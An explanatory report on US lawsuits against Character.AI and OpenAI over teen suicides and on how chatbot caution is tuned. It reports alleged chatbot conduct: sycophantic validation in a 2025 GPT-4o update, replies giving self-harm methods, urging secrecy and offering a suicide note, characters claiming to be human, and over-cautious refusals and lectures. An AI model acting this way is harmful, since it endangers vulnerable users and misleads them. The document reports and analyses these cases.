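# Lawsuits over chatbot harms and how cautiously AI assistants are tuned

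## What can a lawsuit change about a chatbot?

A chatbot, or AI assistant, is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Character.AI, a smaller service, lets people talk with invented characters. Since 2024, families have sued both companies over deaths and injuries that they blame on conversations with these chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, brought one of the most prominent cases against OpenAI, and US states have since filed suits too. Both companies deny the families' claims (Fortune, 2025). Over the same period, both have added age limits, parental controls, crisis detection and more guarded replies.

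It is hard to tell from the order of events whether the suits caused those changes. The answer depends on how engineers make an assistant more or less cautious and on how an injury suit moves through an American court.

### How a developer sets an assistant's caution

After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of behaving. Tuning is everything the developer does after that to shape the assistant's behaviour. A developer can make the assistant more or less cautious in six ways: further training on preferred answers, written behaviour rules, filters that block output, routing to another model, account limits by age, and review by staff.

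A company can change much of a chatbot's behaviour through further training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers first train the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", including whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the written rules, and whether users like it. The model's caution depends on how all these signals are weighted, and a change to one can shift behaviour that nobody meant to change. This method is also slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after May 2024, or about one every ten weeks.

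The written rules are quicker to edit, though an edit may not change a chatbot's behaviour for a while. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which states how its models are meant to behave, gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules in conversation. OpenAI can vary "system" rules by product or by the user's age, and users or outside developers can override most of the rest. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff write the text to describe the behaviour they are aiming for up to three months ahead, and that training can lag behind it. However, changes to the system prompt, a block of instructions that OpenAI places ahead of a conversation, take effect as soon as engineers release them.

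One of the three goals at the start of the 2025 text is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm", and OpenAI says legal staff are among those who weigh in on the rules. A lawsuit could therefore affect the model by influencing those rules, though this doesn't show that any particular rule came from one.

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how long it can take to change a chatbot's behaviour. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that the model had begun flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. They edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI attributed the fault to the combined effect of several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up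 and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already prohibited the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' written rules, cites the update as an example of a model departing from them.

The other four levers sit outside the model:

- A filter is a separate program that checks a message or a draft reply and blocks it if a risk score passes some threshold.
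- Safety routing switches a message that looks sensitive to a different model, whichever model the user chose.
- Age limits attach stricter settings to an account. Where the developer doesn't know the user's age, it has to estimate it. In December 2025 OpenAI also wrote separate behaviour rules for users aged 13 to 17, which it announced in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).
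- In human review, staff read conversations that the software has flagged and decide what to do about them.

None of these requires retraining the main model. Once a filter or a router exists, an engineer can probably change its threshold within hours or days. Building one probably takes months, and the company can expand human review only as fast as it can hire and train reviewers.

### Sycophancy and over-caution

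Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interest. Over-caution is the opposite error, in which the assistant refuses, redirects the user, lectures or adds warnings when a plain, helpful answer would have done no harm.

Suppose a student tells a chatbot the night before a chemistry exam that they feel hopeless about it. A sycophantic chatbot agrees that the course is unfair and that the student has done all anyone could, and praises the idea of not turning up. An over-cautious one treats the word "hopeless" as a sign of an emergency. It gives a crisis line number and suggests seeing a professional, but doesn't help with the chemistry. A decent one offers some sympathy, asks which topics are worst and starts on one of them, while leaving room for the student to say that more is wrong than the exam.

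OpenAI's written rules count both errors as faults. The assistant should act as "a firm sounding board" and not as a sponge that gives out praise. OpenAI lists refusing to translate into German a question about whether cannabis is legal as a violation. When a user admits to suicidal thoughts, a reply that only says the assistant isn't a therapist and gives a helpline number is also a violation, because the assistant ought to acknowledge the feeling and stay with the person. The rules also require a safety-first response whenever context "strongly suggests" a credible risk to life, even if the user has not stated it. Most of the difficulty is in applying that phrase, because a model has to judge the risk from a few lines of text. A mention of one exam and one gloomy word, with nothing else, should not be enough.

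One form of over-caution is over-refusal, which researchers can measure as the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Other forms, such as lectures and needless warnings, are harder to count.

The two errors are opposites, but reducing one doesn't have to increase the other. A developer can train a model to disagree with users more often without making it refuse more often. Blunter tools do force a trade-off, because a filter set to catch every possible crisis will also flag a chemistry student's harmless question. Any default also has to serve a great many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update and acknowledged that no single default could suit them all.

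### What an injury suit has to prove

Lawsuits over health-related AI rest mainly on state law, which differs between states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health*. California's rules matter most for OpenAI. In early 2026, a San Francisco court gathered twelve suits against the company into one coordinated proceeding, JCCP No. 5431, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

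One California complaint includes most of the claims used in these lawsuits. In November 2025 the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, sued OpenAI in Los Angeles. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to withdraw from other people and then encouraged his death. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm McGuireWoods, reviews the main legal theories. OpenAI contests the California suits, and its filings in the coordinated proceeding call ChatGPT "a software-based service" and not a product, which matters because product liability applies only to products.

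**Wrongful death** is a claim by close relatives for what they lost when someone died. A "survival" claim, which families usually file alongside it, covers what the dead person could have sued for.

**Negligence** means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The Shamblins allege that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about their son's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept validating him.

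**Strict product liability** depends on the product itself, not on how careful its maker was. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023), the plaintiff must show a manufacturing defect, a defective design or inadequate warnings. The council's *1202. Strict Liability* explains that a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the maker's design or from other units of the same product. This kind of defect fits a chatbot badly, since huge numbers of people use the same model, and the Shamblins plead defective design and inadequate warnings instead.

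**Design defect** is the claim that a product was dangerous because of how its maker designed it. Under one test, set out in the council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product didn't perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when "used or misused" in a foreseeable way. A company that could have foreseen the misuse therefore can't defeat the claim just by showing that the user broke its rules. The other test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, given the safer designs that were feasible. The Shamblins plead both. One of the safer designs they propose is an assistant that refuses and ends the conversation when a user turns to self-harm. But in the Model Spec it published ten days before they sued, OpenAI instructed the assistant to "never change or quit the conversation" in mental-health conversations, so the family's proposed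 design would have broken OpenAI's own rules. A jury may end up deciding which approach serves a distressed person better, though that is a clinical question.

**Failure to warn** is the claim that a maker did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known about. The council's verdict form for the negligence version, *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability* (2023), has the jury decide whether the maker knew or should have known of the danger. The Shamblins say the missing warning was about psychological dependency, and that a proper one would have made their son more sceptical and prompted him to seek help from people.

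**Causation** links the fault to the harm. In California, the defendant's negligence must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, in the words of the council's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, but it need not be the only cause. This is probably the hardest element to prove in a suicide case, because illness, loneliness and events at home or at work may all have played a part. Chat logs give families an unusually full record of the product's replies, but they can't show what the user would have done after a different reply.

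**Damages** are money to compensate for a loss or, in bad cases, to punish the defendant. An **injunction** is a court order to do or stop doing something.

### When a suit can influence a company

A lawsuit puts pressure on a company as soon as it is filed. The complaint contains only unproven allegations, but it makes news, and the company has to answer reporters as well as the court. OpenAI and Character.AI both told Fortune that they had introduced more parental controls in response to the suits against them, though no court had required it. "In response" is the magazine's paraphrase, however, and companies facing press coverage and new legislation have several reasons to act. Suits also accumulate. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general brought separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, using the same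 outside counsel and large identical passages, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week.

The company usually then asks a judge to dismiss the case on legal grounds alone. It can argue that a chatbot is a service, that the chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, or that the company is protected by Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from claims over what other people post. Early rulings on these points matter to every company with a similar product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let the main claims against Character.AI go ahead, treating its chatbot as a product where the claims concerned specific design features. Courts in social media cases have split on whether a platform is a product. National Law Review contrasts a California court that in 2023 found Facebook "more akin to a service" with a federal court that the same year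 considered the platforms one function at a time. The function-by-function approach should worry a chatbot company more, since it draws attention to things that engineers could have set differently. Still, a ruling that rejects dismissal only lets the case continue and doesn't settle any facts.

Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, can overlap with the early rulings. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists evidence that plaintiffs like to show a jury: internal emails, the results of A/B tests (which try two versions of a product on different users), and comparisons of what the company shipped with what it could have shipped. The April 2025 update is an example of what these documents might reveal. The A/B tests looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI launched it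 anyway. OpenAI volunteered that account, but similar accounts from other companies may come out only under a court order. They can also have effects outside court. Emails and documents from the social media suits have already played a role in legislative hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*.

Discovery may also show which safeguards were feasible. Defendants have a serious argument that a safer design is hard to specify, because nobody programs a language model's sentences one by one and nobody can read the mechanism that produces them. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know at a precise level why a model chooses certain words over others. The argument is strongest for training and much weaker for filters, routing and age limits, where an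 engineer can look up the threshold and testify about who chose it.

A settlement ends the case by agreement. The company pays, promises to change something, or both, usually without admitting fault. The family gets money and certainty, but the public may never see the documents or get a court ruling on the design. A settlement can still encourage other plaintiffs. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 may have "whetted the appetite" of attorneys general, and many of the October claims against OpenAI resemble those Meta had just settled.

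Few cases reach a verdict. The nearest precedents for chatbots come from social media. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and enabling child exploitation. A day later a California jury awarded $6 million in a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the many similar pending cases are worth. Both figures come from *Trillion-Dollar Tech Bandits Are Finally Facing Justice*, an opinion piece by Mabie and Taeb that favours the plaintiffs.

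After a verdict for damages, a company can pay and leave its product unchanged. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) argues from tobacco, pharmaceutical and e-cigarette litigation that money alone is unlikely to make products meaningfully safer, and that lasting change typically takes both damages and court-ordered changes in conduct. Tech Justice Law, which co-developed the report, litigates against chatbot companies and so has an interest in stronger remedies, but the argument holds wherever a company can absorb the payment. State attorneys general often have wider powers than families to seek such orders. New Mexico's attorney general planned a second trial, before a judge alone, to ask for changes to Meta's platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*.

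An injunction against a chatbot company could impose some changes more easily than others. A judge can order an age check or a warning and have someone verify that it exists. Ordering a company to make its model less sycophantic would mean choosing a test, a passing score and someone to rerun the test after every update.

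## What did Character.AI change after it was sued?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Most of what the public knows about his use of the app comes from her complaint, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case ended before a jury could decide whether they were.

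Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit a basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A human therapist who knew nothing about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. According to the complaint, in the boy's last conversation the character he was most attached to asked him to "come home" to her.

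Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included product liability, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She named Google because the founders had worked there on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. Google responded that it had not made or distributed the app.

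She blamed both the characters' behaviour and the design of the app around them. The characters stutter, write "Uhm" and often insist that they are real people. The app did not verify users' ages and gave users no way to report a problem or exclude indecent content. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also criticised a memory feature that she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A developer would have to retune the model to remove the stutter, but could add an age check without changing the model.

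### The first changes to the app

Character.AI announced four main changes between October 2024 and October 2025.

| Announced | Events in court | Change | What it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues the same month | Crisis pop-up, changes for minors, more moderation | Mainly the app around the model |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue on 9 December | Separate model for under-18s | How the characters behave with teenagers |
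| March 2025 | Garcia's case is awaiting a ruling | Weekly reports for parents | What parents can see |
| October 2025 | Five months after the ruling, two months before the settlements | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, with age checks | Who may use the chatbot |

On 23 October 2024 the company posted its condolences to the Setzer family on X and linked to a list of new safety features. The list did not mention the case, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The main feature was a pop-up that would point users to a suicide helpline when the software detected certain words. The pop-up did not change the character's own replies.

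The pop-up also seems to have worked badly. Journalists at Futurism tested it with several suicide-themed characters and found that it rarely appeared, even when they urgently declared suicidal intent. Little had changed weeks later. These informal tests can't establish a failure rate, but explicit declarations should be the easiest messages to catch.

On 9 December 2024, families filed a federal suit in Texas on behalf of two more young users, identified in court papers as J.F., who was 17, and B.R., who was 11. They alleged that the app had made J.F. depressed, led him to harm himself and turned him against his family and church, RetailWire reported. They also alleged that a character had encouraged him to kill his parents.

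Within three days Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers, the clearest case of the company retuning its chatbot after a suit. The company said it wanted to "guide the model away from certain responses or interactions", especially sensitive or suggestive ones, in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that teenagers' characters would stop engaging in romance. The company also added an hourly reminder of time spent and more disclaimers.

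Garcia's suit is a more plausible cause than the Texas suit, despite the timing of the announcement. The company said it had developed the model over the previous month. If so, the work began before the Texas families sued, and their suit could only have affected the date of the announcement.

The teen model could protect only users whom the company knew to be teenagers, so a teenager could avoid it by claiming to be an adult. It also did not hold up well against teenagers who stayed on it. *AI Companions Decoded*, from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, reports that testers easily got around the age gates on several companion apps, as well as Character.AI's special guardrails for teenagers.

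The parental reports of March 2025 were a smaller step. They showed parents each week how long a child had spent on the app, which characters the child talked to most and for how long, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). They did not include what anyone had said. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) adds that the teenager had to switch the reports on and enter the parent's email address. A teenager hiding heavy use, as Garcia says her son did, would have had little reason to switch them on.

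### The May 2025 ruling

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing mainly that the app is a service, not a product, and that the characters' words are speech, which users have a constitutional right to receive. Judge Anne Conway refused most of the request in an order she signed on 20 May 2025.

Florida law does not define "product", and American courts generally don't count words or ideas as products. Conway relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not any idea expressed in it. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app".

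The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a ride-hailing app. Conway treated the missing age checks, the missing reporting tools and the characters' human mannerisms as design, and the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content. Yet a mannerism such as a stutter is also made of words, and it comes from the same model as everything else the character writes. On her reasoning, some of a developer's tuning can count as product design, but she gave no rule for how much. She also wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which could let a plaintiff bring much of the content back into the case as a consequence of the design.

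On speech, the judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as a shop can defend its customers' right to buy, but it still had to show that those rights were at stake. The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, but she found that it had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that they are speech at that stage. She did not rule that they are not speech, and the company could have tried again with fuller evidence.

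Conway let the claims against Google proceed on the theories that it had supplied a component of the app and had knowingly helped distribute a defective product. She dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the conduct involved no physical contact and was not directed at Garcia herself. She postponed deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders. She did not decide whether the design was defective or caused the boy's death, which would have been questions for trial.

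The company responded that it cares deeply about its users' safety, and its lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called the judge's treatment of the First Amendment "cursory". The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the decision would encourage more suits but thought that early wins like this might give plaintiffs "false hope". Families in Colorado and New York later filed suits. Conway's order does not bind other courts because it is a trial judge's ruling.

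### The ban on open-ended chat for teenagers

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, with the limit shrinking as the date approached. They would still be able to make videos and short stories with the characters. About 10% of the app's 20 million users, or roughly two million people, were under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

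Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported the decision alongside the lawsuits and pressure from regulators. In its statement, the company mentioned news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It did not list the lawsuits among its reasons, but a company in litigation would be unlikely to do so.

The company said in the statement that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which explains why it went beyond tuning. The December 2024 teen model was one such control, meant to make certain replies rarer. If the danger is that a teenager spends hours every day with a character that always answers, better replies may not remove it. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, also pointed to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become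 unpredictable, according to a Mashable report that CCStartup reposted.

To enforce its under-18 chat ban, Character.AI built a model that estimates a user's age from the characters they talk to and other data from the site and third parties, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona keeps identity documents for a week and Character.AI never sees them, according to the company's assurances in PiunikaWeb (2025). The model will presumably misjudge some adults who like the same characters as teenagers do, and miss some teenagers with older tastes.

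In an apology to its under-18 users, quoted in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, the company acknowledged that "most of you" used the app creatively and within the rules. It still ended chatbot access for all of them, so teenagers who wrote stories with the characters lost the same feature as those in danger. Anand said that a user backlash would not change the decision.

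Child safety advocates praised the ban, but the announcement also raised questions about how the company would check ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). According to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), lawyers for the families worried about how the company would carry out the ban and about teenagers suddenly losing a character they had come to depend on. The worry about teenagers is a serious one if the plaintiffs are right that the app creates such dependence. The four-week wind-down gave those users a little time to adjust.

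### Settlements, state action and bankruptcy

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the same defendants settled four other suits in Texas, Colorado and New York. The terms were not available, and the filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

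Without a verdict, nobody outside the case can tell how strong the evidence was. No jury decided whether the human mannerisms were a defect, or whether a crisis pop-up or an age check would have saved Sewell Setzer, and the company's internal documents did not come out at trial. It is also unclear whether the agreements require the company to keep any of its changes. About a week later, Character.AI and the plaintiffs' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. The statement is weak evidence that the steps work, because the two sides had just settled.

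The settlements did not end the company's legal trouble. Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against the company and both founders dated 8 January, the next day. The state alleges that they marketed the app as safe for young people while it exposed minors to sexual content and encouraged self-harm, and that the company collected children's data without parental consent. It is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on these allegations either. The ban on teenage chat had been in force for six weeks when the complaint was filed, which suggests that making a product safer does little to protect a company from claims about the past.

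In October 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Disney has offered $20 million for rights to some of the technology, and Character Technologies says it will wind down the platform if it can't complete a sale.

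The lawsuits were only part of the reason for the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports, from Adams's court declaration, that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would have been losing money even without the lawsuits. To save money, it also stopped developing its own models and began tuning freely available ones. The switch may have changed how the characters behave as much as any safety measure did.

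In late November, 42 state attorneys general moved to stop Character.AI from selling its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). State officials say the chats include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*).

A coalition of 40 had already raised a different concern in October, telling the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI's strongest response to the suits was to exclude teenagers rather than retune the model. This protects teenagers only while the age checks catch them and the rule stays in place,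 and a new owner could lift the rule by changing an account setting. It also does nothing for adults who become dependent on a character.

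## What do the suits against OpenAI say about how ChatGPT was tuned?

Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI was largely about the design of an app, but Adam Raine's parents targeted something more specific, the written rules that OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after their son died by suicide at 16. On 22 October their lawyers, Jay Edelson and colleagues, filed a *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which accuses OpenAI of twice weakening its rules on self-harm before Adam died.

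The Raines are right that OpenAI changed the wording of its published rules, but none of the published versions allowed ChatGPT to encourage self-harm. The family's case looks stronger on how OpenAI tested the model and how it responded to its own warning signs.

### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. His parents allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to keep his plans from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They blame five features of GPT-4o, the model he used: sycophancy, human-like mannerisms, constant availability, replies that invite another message, and a memory that stored personal details.

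OpenAI's moderation software gives each message a score for how likely it is to contain self-harm content. The Raines draw these figures from their son's chats and the scores:

- He mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.
- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
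- By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

The Raines' lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as the couple's son did. That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reply that names a suicide helpline also counts as a mention, and chatbots tend to write more than teenagers do. The flagged messages matter more, because the Raines say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with their son, no matter how many messages were flagged.

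The software was also less capable than the family suggests when they argue that it had "every capability needed" to identify a user at high risk. They report that it gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which they say showed preparations for his death. A filter that misses such a picture may well be defective, but that is a different fault from detecting a clear risk and failing to act on it.

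*News Alert* (2025), a press summary from the lawyers, adds that the share of his chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April, while his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to 300. At those rates, he was sending about 50 such messages a day in April, far more than the 20 or so a week that the software flagged. Either the lawyers used a much broader definition of self-harm language or the software missed most of these messages, and it should be possible to tell which from the full chat logs.

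### Three versions of the self-harm rules

The Raines say that from July 2022 to May 2024 OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", but the guideline they cite is narrower. It called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requested inappropriate content, and it defined the self-harm category as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. Someone who admits to feeling suicidal is not asking for such content. The family also calls these refusals "hard stops", but the passage they quote doesn't tell ChatGPT to end a conversation.

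OpenAI wrote the guideline for the people who reviewed sample answers during training. According to its *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company published only "a portion" of its guidance, on political and controversial topics. It may have had separate instructions about distressed users that nobody outside the company has seen. It is also unclear whether the wording stayed the same for two years, since Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated the July text in December.

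The second version is the first Model Spec, which OpenAI published on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. It contains the instruction the Raines quote, that in conversations about mental health the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". They argue that engagement became "the primary directive" and that the ban on encouraging self-harm came second. But OpenAI ranked the ban higher. The statement that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" was a rule, which users and outside developers could not override, while staying in the conversation was a default, which they could. The passage about staying in the conversation also included a reminder of the rule.

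The Raines also say that this document "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. But OpenAI wrote in the document that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documents it already used in training. Five days would also have been too short to retrain GPT-4o on a new text. If the mental-health passage came from the older material, ChatGPT's behaviour may have changed well before May 2024, and if the passage was new, the change probably came later.

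The third version dates from 12 February 2025, two months before Adam Raine died. His parents allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" and merely told ChatGPT to take extra care and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". OpenAI did move the subject. In 2024 the ban appeared under information hazards, a category that OpenAI listed as disallowed in 2025, but the new version put self-harm in a separate section on risky situations.

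However, OpenAI kept the ban in that section, under the heading "Do not encourage self-harm". The ban had "platform" authority, so neither users nor developers could override it. The copyright rules, which the Raines cite as the strict ones, had the same authority. In the accompanying example, a user asks about methods, and the approved answer is to decline and offer a helpline. An answer that lists methods is marked as a violation. The "imminent harm" instruction is a different rule, with examples about a gas leak and unstable scaffolding. *News Alert* is therefore wrong to claim that OpenAI "downgraded the prohibition on encouragement". The family is more careful in the complaint, acknowledging that the prohibition remained and arguing that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

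OpenAI did strengthen the other instruction, from "should not" change or quit the conversation to "should never". Under the same edition, the assistant commits a violation if it says it is uncomfortable with the subject and suggests another, so the instruction was probably meant to stop ChatGPT from brushing people off. The Raines see it as a way to keep users talking. Whatever the motive, the instruction rules out ending a conversation as a last resort when the model is handling it badly. OpenAI kept the instruction in the edition it published five days after the amended complaint.

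The Raines have another good point about the text, in which OpenAI told the assistant to assume good intentions and never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the February edition, this instruction concerns requests that might involve crime, and it doesn't apply where another rule already forbids the answer. But a model learns habits from many examples and may apply them outside the section they came from. A habit of assuming innocence could be dangerous with a teenager whose earlier messages should have caused alarm.

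The family says that their son's use of ChatGPT "skyrocketed" after OpenAI edited its written rules in February 2025, but they also say that ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January, so the edit can't explain those earlier replies. It may not explain many of the later ones either, since OpenAI's training can lag behind its written rules.

### Training and testing

Most of the replies the Raines quote appear to have broken OpenAI's rules rather than resulted from them. If so, the main fault lay in how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o. The Raines also argue this, alleging, citing press reports, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event.

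They also cite test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with GPT-5, its next major model. By their reading, GPT-4o scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. OpenAI presumably chose difficult conversations for the second test, so ChatGPT would have failed less often in ordinary use. But Adam Raine's conversations were long, and single-question tests would have missed the problem.

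On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family calls this explanation a "distraction" from the rule changes. The acknowledgment may be better evidence for them than the rule changes, because it is an admission by the defendant and doesn't depend on a disputed reading of the Model Spec.

The family also wants OpenAI to restore the refusal rule, and this disagreement is partly clinical. They cite a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians recommended a standard reply to anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would say that it is not human and can't provide the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or to a helpline. OpenAI's rules count replies much like this one as violations. But the clinicians did not recommend a return to the 2022 refusal,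 which didn't refer people to anyone.

### What the Raines want a court to order

The family is seeking damages and a refund of their son's subscription. They also want punitive damages, alleging that OpenAI acted with malice and "conscious disregard" for the safety of vulnerable minors. The rule changes are important to that claim. The family's lawyers say the new allegations turn the case from one about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct.

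They also want an injunction that would require OpenAI to:

- verify every user's age, and require parental consent and provide parental controls for minors;
- end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of self-harm or suicide;
- refuse questions about methods in a way that users cannot get around;
- notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
- warn users about psychological dependency, and stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures;
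- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor;
- delete models and training data built from minors' conversations without appropriate safeguards.

OpenAI could meet most of these demands without retraining ChatGPT. The deletion order would cost the most, since it could cover GPT-4o and models derived from it. The demand for refusals that nobody can get around may be impossible to meet, because no developer is known to have built a language model with such refusals.

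Automatically ending conversations would affect users most, and the family's complaint describes the trigger in two ways. In the final list of demands it is a discussion of methods, but elsewhere it is "self-harm content" in general. Under the broader version, ChatGPT could end the conversation as soon as someone said they were thinking about suicide. A court would have to choose between the two before engineers could build the feature.

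OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and other protections. The Raines called the first of these "cosmetic", partly because parents had to find the controls and switch them on.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's answer, filed on 25 November 2025, mainly disputes causation. The company called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Its lawyers wrote that the teenager told ChatGPT he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. He also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

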